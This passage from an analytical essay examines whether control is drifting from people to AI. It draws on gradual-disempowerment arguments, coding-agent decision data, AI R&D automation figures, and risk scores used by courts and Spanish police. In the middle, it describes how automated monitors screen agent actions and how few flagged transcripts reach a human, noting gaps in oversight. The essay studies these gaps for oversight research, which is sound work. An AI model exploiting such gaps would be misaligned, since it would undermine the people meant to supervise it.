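These systems may not keep one another in check. If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the proceeds, for example, citizens would depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of the money on influencing policy and public opinion, as tobacco companies did.

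No AI has to seek power for this to happen. Each system can follow its instructions exactly while firms, governments and individuals respond to their own incentives. Companies that insist on strict human oversight would be at a disadvantage. People would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, so those skills could start to decline before AI was good enough to take over.

The result might look like success for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues use the term relative disempowerment for a situation in which people grow richer while their share of influence shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a wealthy economy because AI-run activities outbid them for land and energy. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in a profile also called *Gradual Disempowerment*, imagines an early sign of trouble. A company's board is still free to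 overrule its AI, but when it tries to change direction against the AI's advice, the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several remedies, including mandatory human oversight for critical decisions and taxes on AI revenue, but they expect most limits on AI's influence to be stopgaps. The more value people give up by following a rule, the greater their incentive to evade it, and countries that limit AI may fall behind those that don't. They conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

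The argument rests on history and incentives rather than on measurements of lost influence. Its most doubtful step is the claim that people would lose political power if their labour were no longer needed. Pensioners do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, though it had strong institutions beforehand. A defender could reply that pensioners' votes count partly because working people run the elections and would refuse to cancel them. A society that needs almost nobody's labour has no precedent, so these examples cannot settle the question.

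In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. He argues that they show a society moving towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas history is full of conflict, organised resistance and trends that reversed. People respond to what they believe is happening, which is why a rumour of bankruptcy can start a run on a sound bank. If enough people believe that AI is taking away their influence, they may act long before it is true.

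This is a good objection to any forecast of a smooth decline. But Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, and they argue that the same economic pressures would weaken it. They and Jedlička disagree about how strong the resistance would be, which neither paper measures. Jedlička also doesn't claim that conflict would end well. He expects the future to branch, reverse or jump, and thinks that anticipation of advanced AI may itself cause some of the worst disruption.

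80,000 Hours lists other objections. Advanced AI might help people solve the problem, or the loss of influence might be real but fall short of a catastrophe. Some people might even welcome the outcome.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to remain in control, as they argue in an essay and a newsletter both called AI as Normal Technology. They think people should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, and they expect its effects to be profound but slow. A more capable model changes little until companies build products with it, users learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Better models can't remove the obstacles at these later stages. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-20th-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

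Narayanan and Kapoor think individuals, companies and governments have many opportunities to shape AI's effects, because its benefits and harms come when people put it to use. They also argue that people can control AI without first aligning its values with human values, and that such control does not seem particularly hard to achieve.

Radiology fits their account. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. The Mayo Clinic has since deployed more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, but by 2025 it also employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016, according to Prospect. This is good evidence that AI doesn't quickly replace a profession, but weaker evidence about control, because a hospital can employ more radiologists while each follows the software more closely.

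Adoption can also be fast when there are few obstacles, as it was when Claude Code's users began approving shell commands in advance. Programmers could do this by editing a settings file, while a hospital might have to consult its regulator, insurer and staff before making a similar change.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that a technology can spread gradually and still be unlike earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The paper calls both predictions already false or soon to be. Better forecasts would give a board more reason to follow its AI adviser on strategy, and superior persuasion would make the adviser harder to resist.

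Assistance could also drift into control if adoption is slow. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* describes an interview in which Narayanan himself foresees chief executives who could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. If that happens, the obstacles to adoption will only have delayed the transfer of strategic decisions. The delay could still be valuable if organisations used it to choose which decisions to keep.

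Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, which brings them closer to Kulveit and colleagues than the titles suggest. Both make claims about what people do with AI once they have it. Kulveit and colleagues expect organisations to follow their incentives, while Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise that people can still choose otherwise. The hospital example suggests that both can be right in different places. An organisation that bears the losses from its own errors has a reason to keep people where they are useful, but one that passes those losses on to others will probably need outside pressure to do so.

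### What people say they want to keep

Customers could provide some of that pressure if they insisted on having the final say. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. They wrote 45 scenarios covering nine areas of life, and each participant rated one from each area. In 15% of the 2,601 ratings, participants wanted the AI to do the entire task, and in 16% they wanted it to do none of it. They chose full delegation most often for communication (25%) and travel (21%), and least often for mental health (10%).

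Some participants who accepted some AI involvement wanted the AI to do most of the task but stop at the points that mattered. One wanted an agent to find appointment times and ask before confirming any. Wheeler and colleagues call this "bounded autonomy" and present it as a general preference.

Their own count supports that conclusion less than they suggest. Participants explicitly kept the right to review, approve or override what the AI did in only 8.8% of the 2,156 usable descriptions, while in 48% they asked the AI to carry out the task itself. The true demand for control may be higher, because some participants probably took their final say for granted and those who wanted no AI were not asked the question. About two-thirds of the descriptions were requests for help or collaboration, but a person can collaborate with an AI without having the final say.

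Participants wanted to delegate more when they trusted the AI more, expected to save money or had already used AI for the same task. Trust mattered most, and each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with nearly half a point more automation, after adjustment for other factors. If good experiences build trust, people's limits on delegation will move as the AI improves, as the drift argument predicts. But the survey questioned each person only once, so it can't show that anyone's limits moved, and people who like delegating may have tried AI sooner.

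The scenarios were also hypothetical, and it is easier to want approval over important steps than to review them. The paper opens with an imagined user who approves four of her agent's actions with a tap. Claude Code's users could also approve each step, and they approved almost all of them.

Participants were not willing to pay much for these services either. Their median offer for an automated version of a task was $10 as a single payment or $5 a month. At $60 an hour, $5 buys five minutes of a human checker's time, so users who wanted the agent's work checked would mostly have to check it themselves.

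## From operational to strategic decisions in software and AI research

Cost and competition can explain why organisations stop checking an AI's operational decisions. According to the drift argument, strategic decisions follow. This is harder to observe because organisations make few strategic decisions and rarely publish how they make them. The most data comes from software, where a coding agent leaves a transcript of what it and its user wrote. The companies that build these agents have begun to count which decisions the user made and which the agent made.

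### Who decides what in a coding session

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by some 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). It then attributed each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions, so Anthropic concludes that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it.

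That division supports the claim that operational decisions pass to AI first, and it does not yet show that strategic ones have followed. But Anthropic's "planning" category includes more than strategy. Suppose a user asks for a faster website and says the work is done when every page loads within a second, and Claude chooses to store ready-made copies of the pages. The user has made two of the three planning decisions, which is close to the average, and has made every strategic one, because the choice of approach is operational. If Claude instead proposed the goal and the user chose the approach and the stopping point, the session would get the same score, even though the goal is a strategic decision.

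The count also assigns each decision to only one party. If a user picks from a list of approaches that Claude drew up, the planning decision probably counts as the user's, so the 70% may overstate users' authority.

Drift would appear as a fall in the users' share over time, but Anthropic reports the shares as a single average for the seven months. The figures also leave out sessions that run without a person in the conversation, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. People presumably make fewer of the decisions in those sessions.

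Users who know the subject still get better results. The classifier rated each user's expertise at the task by how precisely they directed Claude, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected it more often than it corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she can state exactly which rules her script must enforce. Novices reached a verified success, one with hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time and everyone else 5–7%. A programming background mattered much less. People in software jobs reached verified success in about 30% of sessions and people in other jobs in about 26%.

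Experts also delegated more. Claude took about 12 actions for each expert prompt, compared with about 5 for each novice prompt. This fits the view of Butler's second Erewhonian, who thought a spade lengthens a man's arm, since the people who know best what they want get the most work out of the agent.

The evidence has a circularity, however, because expertise and success are both judged from the same transcript. When a session goes well, Claude has less reason to correct the user, who may then look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions that matched in kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupation. This helps account for experts choosing easier tasks, but it doesn't remove the circularity.

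If the benefit of expertise is real, it gives users a reason to maintain theirs, which the bed manager in the earlier example did not have. But most of the gain comes between novice and intermediate, so users may only have reason to keep a working knowledge of the subject. Anthropic points out that if expertise began to help less, this would suggest models were supplying the judgement that users now bring.

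### From doing the task to choosing the problem

Junior engineers usually carry out tasks that others specify. With experience, they are given a goal and work out the method themselves, and the most senior engineers decide which problems are worth working on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses this progression to describe how far the company's model, Claude, has come.

| What the engineer receives | Anthropic's example | What the engineer decides | Claude's position by spring 2026 |
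|---|---|---|---|
| A specified task | Fix an export button that doesn't work | How to carry it out | Wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged |
| A goal | Find out why the network slows under heavy load | The method | Succeeded in 76% of the most open-ended tasks |
| An open brief | What should the team build next quarter? | The problem | Well behind people |

The decisions in the top two rows are operational, and those in the bottom row are strategic. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, although another Claude model was the judge. In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little more than some text about the incident. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the one responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, while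 a person would normally need two to three days.

Claude has also chosen methods in research. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score compared the strong model's performance under weak supervision with its performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models, so somebody still had to judge whether a high score reflected real progress on the problem.

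Anthropic tried to measure that kind of judgement with a "next step" test. In Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026, it found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a detour while investigating an open-ended problem. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's actual next step. Anthropic's best model of November 2025 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and its best model of April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

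These percentages don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic picked the moments because the researchers had gone wrong, and it acknowledges that the comparison is not like for like. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates hold for the best model, always following its suggestions would beat always following the researcher's only if the researcher was about to go wrong in more than two-thirds of moments, which is unlikely for a working researcher.

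The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because every model was tested on the same 129 moments. Each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. A judge shown the ending may also favour suggestions that resemble it, and a Claude judge may favour reasoning like its own.

Choosing the next step in an investigation is also an operational decision, because somebody has already chosen what to investigate. Anthropic treats the result as an early signal about research judgement in general, reasoning that research is largely a series of such steps. But a researcher can choose every step well and still be working on a question that doesn't matter.

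### How much of its own development Claude leads

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures on its research and development. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of the work AI performs, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. To measure AI's share of the work, Anthropic used a scale by the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 to AL5. Mint describes four of the levels.

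| Level | Part played by AI | Part played by people |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | None | Do all the work |
| AL3 ("collaborates") | Performs large portions of a task | Direct it closely |
| AL4 ("leads") | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt | Supervise |
| AL5 | Identifies the problem, then develops, tests and deploys a solution | None |

Anthropic estimated each level's share of the work from internal records, including messages on Slack. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. At least about another 64% was at the "collaborates" level, and none was at AL5. A Reuters article in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting figure as 1% in March, which makes the rise steeper.

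Even so, people could have kept every strategic decision during that rise. At AL4 a person still writes the high-level prompt, which sets the goal. The scale is also bad at detecting the next stage of drift, because AL5 requires both that the AI choose the problem and that people stop taking part. If Claude proposed the problems and a manager approved them without much thought, AI would be making strategic decisions while the index still showed AL4.

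Anthropic's index is a prototype, and Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* lists weaknesses the company acknowledges, including the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work. The change from under 1% to 26% is too large for measurement problems alone to explain, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

How much control people have at AL4 depends on what "supervise" means in practice. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screened each action before it took effect. Out of more than a billion decisions that month, it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in all. A separate system read transcripts afterwards and flagged about 100,000 a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a human.

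People therefore saw one flagged transcript in 2,000. According to Business Today, the system flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a weekly total of 50 to 100 million, so people saw roughly one transcript in every one or two million through this channel. This is not necessarily negligent, because the channel exists to catch misbehaviour, most transcripts are presumably routine, and the engineers who set the agents to work also look at the results. But AI systems choose nearly everything that Anthropic's human safety reviewers see, much as an adviser who controls the agenda chooses the options.

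### Slower change at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published less dramatic figures in October 2026 with its model Gemini 4 Argon. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), its safety report found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and rated the risk of such acceleration as low for now. AI wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. People checked every change before release and remained central to choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing training problems.

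These two percentages show that the share of code AI writes reveals little about how much control it has. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) had reported the same share for the whole of Google in April, up from 25% in 2024. Engineers at DeepMind fully delegated only 11.9% of code changes in September, though that share had grown by more than half from 7.5% in April.

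DeepMind's 11.9% and Anthropic's 26% measure different things, so they don't contradict each other. DeepMind counted code changes that people had handed over entirely to AI, while Anthropic counted all kinds of research and development work, including work that a person supervised. The laboratories may differ in how much they have automated, but these figures don't measure that difference.

DeepMind also tracks an index of its models' scores on 92 tests. Since April 2026 the index had risen about 30% faster than before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

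The company's leaders were more enthusiastic. That same month, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create the next version of themselves. In The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs the laboratory, calls recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress. Here the phrase means AI that helps scientists design, train and debug the next model, which is assistance, though it often means an AI that designs its own successor without people. An executive can therefore speak of recursive self-improvement while people still choose every goal. It is still hard to see how recursive self-improvement could be a major factor in November if there was no significant acceleration in October.

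### Asking the staff

Companies often judge how far AI has taken over by asking their employees, and DeepMind's assessment drew on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has described problems with such surveys. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was nowhere near automating research. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

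METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found the survey too crude to support that conclusion. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was zero. The survey's title and wording suggested that its purpose was to rule the danger out. Anthropic sought clarification only from the five people who at first gave a more worrying answer. One never directly answered the question, and METR criticised the company for counting that as a "no".

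All these flaws would make AI look less capable than it was. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports of the model automating a field of research.

Employees can also overestimate how much AI speeds up their work. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR called these polls very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

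That estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed 11 weeks of access to the company's data and staff. Outsiders can't check it properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reported that research advanced mainly through AI assistance to people. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's warning that there are "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

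The available measurements all indicate that people at both companies still choose the direction of research, even where AI does most of the work. The measurements differ on how quickly the rest is changing, and the staff surveys are too weak to settle the question.

### Whether choosing the goal is enough

The drift argument may stop at operational decisions if people still choose the problems. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic considers a version of this objection, which holds that the work people still do matters most and that without it Claude is only a capable assistant. Anthropic replies that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, rather than from flashes of insight, and that Claude now does this work well. METR likewise argued that progress could still become dramatically faster if AI carried out all the research and people only set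 its direction.

Both replies concern speed, which doesn't by itself make an assistant the decision-maker but does affect control indirectly. Anthropic observes that people who spend their time on direction while Claude does the rest each steer far more work than before. In Aghion and Tirole's model, when a principal's attention is spread this way, her advisers gain more real authority.

A different reply is that choices of method can limit which goals are available. Suppose a research team asks an agent to compare five ways of training a model. To save money, the agent tests them on a very small model, where two methods that help only at full size appear useless. The team's leaders then choose among the other three. They make the strategic decision, but the agent's operational decision about how to test has already removed two of their options. In the safety project that the Claude agents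 carried out, small-scale results were a poor guide to full-sized models, which shows that this risk is realistic.

Small effects of this kind can add up. Imagine that the team could pursue 20 directions, and that each choice of method has a 1% chance of closing off any given direction. After 200 choices, the expected number still open is

20 × 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7.

If people can easily reopen nine out of ten of the closed directions, the chance of a lasting closure falls to 0.1% per choice, and about 16 directions remain. The figures are invented, but they illustrate how heavily the argument depends on reversibility, meaning whether people can take back a delegated decision in practice.

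In software, AI may make decisions easier to reverse. In April 2026, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. An agent that can do this can also rewrite a program whose design has become an obstacle, but it can't recover the computing power a company has used to train the wrong model or the months a rival has gained.

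People also have to know about a choice before they can reverse it. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Another said that colleagues used to ask each other for small favours, such as help with a script, and that each favour created some mutual awareness. People now ask Claude for that help. These are isolated remarks that Anthropic selected, but they point to a real loss of awareness. A research director has always depended on junior staff to choose methods, so it may make little difference to her if an AI chooses them instead, except that she loses a source of information beyond the official report. A human junior might mention a discarded option over lunch.

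The pace of Anthropic's progress is a possible case of operational choices shaping a strategic one. How fast to build more powerful AI, and when to stop, is a strategic decision. On 12 September 2026 the chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that in November METR found the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because its staff were using AI. Each engineer who used Claude to finish a job sooner made an operational decision, and together those decisions helped double the pace that Amodei wanted the industry to reduce.

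Anthropic's acceleration is not a clear case of drift, because the company wanted better models and knew that it was speeding up. It has also said that less cautious developers might catch up if it slowed down alone. Competition limited its choice, and nothing suggests that Claude's advice did. But the case shows that people can keep the formal right to set a goal while their organisation's everyday work makes one option steadily harder to choose.

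The objection is therefore right about who names the goals at present, but naming them gives people control only if they can find out which options the chosen methods have ruled out. Anthropic's session data and automation index can't show whether people do find out, because both measure who made a decision or did the work and don't record which options had already been ruled out.

### Advice on business and government strategy

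There is very little direct evidence about AI advice on strategy outside software. The managers and finance staff in Anthropic's session data were mostly using a coding tool for programming, data analysis or documents, so their sessions reveal little about how they would decide whether to close a factory. Park asked AI models strategic questions but had no managers act on the answers, and the managers in Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof's experiment had human advisers.

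The rest is mostly prediction, such as the scenarios in which Narayanan and 80,000 Hours imagine chief executives and boards relying on AI. On government strategy, these studies include no experiments comparable to Park's. An official who uses a chatbot to draft a paper on defence or energy policy may be getting harmless help with the wording or may be letting it choose the options the minister will see, and the finished paper would look much the same either way.

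Better evidence will come slowly. A study that followed 100 hospital boards would observe only 100 budgets a year. The researchers would need each board's drafts and conversations, which few boards would release, and several more years to learn whether the budgets had been good. By then the AI models would have changed many times, so the findings would describe models the boards no longer used.

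## How public institutions treat a machine's recommendation

Few records show how governments use AI advice on strategy, but public bodies have used statistical scores in decisions about individuals for decades. Courts use them to decide whom to release before trial, prisons to decide who may go home on leave, and police to decide which women need protection. Researchers and officials have sometimes counted how often decision-makers depart from the scores. Many of these tools are far simpler than a language model and do little more than add up points for answers on a form, so any authority they have can't come from superior intelligence.

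### Who takes the blame

An official who overrules a machine's recommendation risks more personal blame than one who follows it. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, describes this pressure in Spanish public administration. Employees who depart from the software must justify themselves in writing, and if a prisoner they released against its advice commits a crime, they answer for it alone. If they followed the software, their superiors treat the same crime as a flaw in the protocol. He relies on legal texts, audits and other scholars' work, and didn't measure how often fear of blame changes a decision.

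Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, turned the idea into a model that can be tested on judges. In a simplified version, a judge thinks a defendant has a probability q of committing a crime if released. Such a crime would cost the judge K in blame, and detaining the defendant costs the judge D whatever happens. The judge releases the defendant if

q < D/K.

A recommendation can change K without giving the judge any new information about the defendant. In the table, D is 1 and the values of K are invented.

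| Recommendation | Cost to the judge if a released defendant commits a crime (K) | The judge releases if the risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10% |
| Release | 5 | 20% |
| Detain | 20 | 5% |

A judge who puts the risk at 7% would release the defendant if the software made no recommendation, but would detain the same person if it recommended detention.

### American judges and risk scores

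Until June 2011, Kentucky judges saw each defendant's predicted risk but received no recommendation. After that, the tool also recommended not requiring money bail if the risk was low or moderate. The predictions stayed the same, so judges who used the tool only as information had no reason to change their decisions. Albright compared low- and moderate-risk cases with high-risk ones, which came with no such recommendation, and found that lenient decisions rose by 10 to 15 percentage points, or about 50%.

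Albright argues that the recommendation gave judges "reputational cover", because part of the blame for a violent crime would now fall on the legislature that had written the recommendation. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the recommendation was also a legal default and some judges may have respected the new law.

Even so, the median Kentucky judge overruled the recommendation in about two-thirds of cases, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018). The share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial rose only from 63% to 67% after the reform, and within a couple of years it was lower than before.

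The two findings are compatible. If a rise of 10 to 15 percentage points was an increase of about 50%, judges had been lenient in only 20–30% of these cases before and were still strict in most of them afterwards. A recommendation can therefore change many decisions even if officials reject it most of the time. The override rate, the share of recommendations that people reject or change, measures how often officials disagree with the machine, but not what they would have done without it.

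Judges in Virginia were also free to ignore their tool, which recommended alternatives to prison or jail for the nonviolent offenders with the lowest risk. The median judge granted an alternative to about 40% of those recommended for one. The strictest judges did so for around 20% and the most lenient for almost 70%. The scores had some influence. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, a working paper by Stevenson and Doleac (2019), compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off. Those who narrowly qualified for a recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges appeared to use the scores less over time, which is the opposite of what the drift argument predicts.

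Many of the judges' departures from the tool's recommendations favored young defendants. Young people reoffend more often and so get higher risk scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If judges had always followed the tool, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older ones; it actually rose by 4. By rejecting the tool's operational advice, the judges kept control over the strategic decision of how much public safety to give up to spare young people prison.

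Judges' independence from the tool did not make it work better. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

These cases are strong evidence that officials don't automatically defer to a score, but weaker evidence against the idea that they defer to avoid blame. In both states the tool mostly recommended leniency. Voters may punish a judge for releasing someone who then commits a crime, but they seldom notice when someone is detained needlessly, so a judge could overrule these recommendations at little personal risk. A tool that recommended detention might meet much less resistance. New Jersey's experience also suggests that incentives matter. The governor appoints judges there, and two successive governors supported bail reform. Jail populations fell sharply after a reform that included risk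 scores, although the reform changed other things too.

Virginia's separate risk score for sex offenders was meant to justify longer sentences for those at high risk, and could not justify shorter ones. Sentences nevertheless fell on average, perhaps because a low score gave judges what Stevenson and Doleac call a "political shield" against blame if the offender committed another crime.

### Spain's VioGén and RisCanvi

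Spanish police have used VioGén since 2007 to assess the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. An officer fills in a form about the violence, the man and the victim, and the system assigns a risk level that determines the minimum police protection. At the extreme level, police guard the woman around the clock. Police had made more than eight million assessments by January 2026 (El País, *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo*, 2026). The system held roughly 110,000 active cases that September (Baena, *En España hay 111.166 casos activos y supervisados de víctimas de violencia*, 2026).

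Spanish officials told The New York Times that police officers accept the VioGén algorithm's score about 95% of the time, according to the newspaper's investigation, which appeared in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Martínez Cristóbal cites a 2022 audit in which police had changed about 5% of scores. But AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* traces the 95% figure to a 2014 study. All three reports may depend on that study, so nobody outside the ministry can say with confidence how often officers override the system now.

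The rules also limit overrides. Under the protocol that the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad (2025), Spain's state secretariat for security, put into effect on 30 June 2025, an officer can raise the automatic risk level but not lower it. The same protocol describes the final decision as the officer's, whether or not the officer agrees with the system. In El Español's *VioGén 2.0, el nuevo sistema del Gobierno que 'blinda' a víctimas* (2026), the head of a university team updating VioGén says the secretariat will not allow an algorithm to decide alone. Yet when an officer thinks the automatic level is too high, it stands. The government openly chose to let the system's judgment replace the officer's in these cases, and it had a good reason, since a woman can be killed if the danger to her is underestimated.

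Workload is a better explanation than fear of blame for officers accepting 95% of the system's scores. Martínez Cristóbal reports that the specialist units are overloaded and that officers who disagree with the system must write an extra report. The report takes time immediately, whereas very few cases end in a killing. Officers who feared blame should raise scores often, because raising a level unnecessarily wastes some patrol time, while leaving it too low may mean having to explain a death.

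Officers can also influence the result less visibly, because they fill in the form themselves and can mark an indicator as present, absent or unknown. An officer with a firm view can interpret doubtful answers to fit it, and the system would record no override. The override rate may therefore understate how much officers decide.

At least 247 women were killed by a current or former partner between 2007 and 2024 after a VioGén assessment. A judicial review examined 98 killings, and The New York Times found that VioGén had rated 55 of those victims at negligible or low risk. Officers could raise the scores, but we can't tell from these figures whether they would have judged better without VioGén. The scores were somewhat informative, since 14% of women rated at low risk reported further harm, compared with 8% of those rated at negligible risk.

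The ministry has kept changing the tool. The 2025 protocol abolished the negligible risk level, partly because some women given that rating later suffered serious attacks. *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (Borraz, 2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that the caretaker government had analysed dozens of murders and attempted murders and was preparing another protocol, which the next government will have to introduce. El País had earlier listed attempted strangulation and attacks during pregnancy among the planned new indicators. Police officers may defer to VioGén in individual cases, but people in the ministry still decide what it measures and what each risk level requires.

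RisCanvi, which Catalonia's prisons have used since 2009, estimates the risk that a prisoner will reoffend, become violent or fail to return from leave. Prison staff interview each prisoner about every six months and enter the results. The system rates the risk as low, medium or high, and about a hundred staff validators confirm or change the rating. A Catalan official said around 2021 that validators agreed with the algorithm in at least 95% of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*.

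That figure doesn't show how much the algorithm influences validators. If validators working alone would have reached the same level as the algorithm in 94% of cases, the algorithm changes about one decision in 100, but if they would have agreed in only 70%, it changes about 25 in 100. To find out, the prisons would have to ask validators for their own judgement before showing them the score.

Following the score may also be sensible. *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) tested a machine-learning version of RisCanvi and found that people predicted reoffending more accurately with its help. Castillo Ocaranza, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, considers it about as accurate as human experts and more lenient.

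Validators who want to know when to disagree get conflicting guidance. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* (2025) reports that the Catalan government said an audit it had commissioned found a "robust predictive capacity". Martínez Cristóbal cites the same audit as showing that the full version missed 72% of the prisoners who went on to reoffend violently. He also reads it as evidence of discrimination, while Euronews (2024) reported that the auditors had found no "serious discriminatory biases". If specialists can't agree on what the audit found, a prison psychologist with one file and one score has little chance of spotting when the tool is wrong.

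### Blame without control

Following a machine's recommendation does not always protect a person from blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in which people were blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system bears the moral and legal responsibility when it fails, which protects the reputation of the system and its builders.

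One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident far worse. Managers had known for weeks about the clogging that set off the accident, but early news reports blamed mainly human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects to treating those mistakes as the whole explanation.

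The operators had overridden an automatic safety system, so the blame mechanism would predict their fate. In Elish's more recent example, a self-driving Uber car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona in 2018, and the safety driver faced possible criminal charges even though she had not overridden anything. Her job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency. Protection from blame seems to depend on the job an institution has given the person. A Kentucky judge who follows a recommendation has done what the legislature asked, but a safety driver who lets the car drive has failed at her only task.

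*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, treats delegation as a transfer of authority together with responsibility and accountability. In a moral crumple zone, a person remains accountable after control has moved to the machine. An institution can benefit from that arrangement. If the imaginary hospital's software sends a confused patient to the wrong ward, the hospital can blame the bed manager who signed the schedule. It therefore has a reason to keep her signing long after she has stopped influencing the schedule, and outsiders will go on believing that she is in charge.

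### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union has ruled on whether an official's signature is enough to make a decision a human one. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects on them. When AlgorithmWatch reported on RisCanvi, the Spanish law professor Alejandro Huergo said that this article had "a big hole" for such systems. An authority could call the score advice and the official's approval the decision, and the article would not apply.

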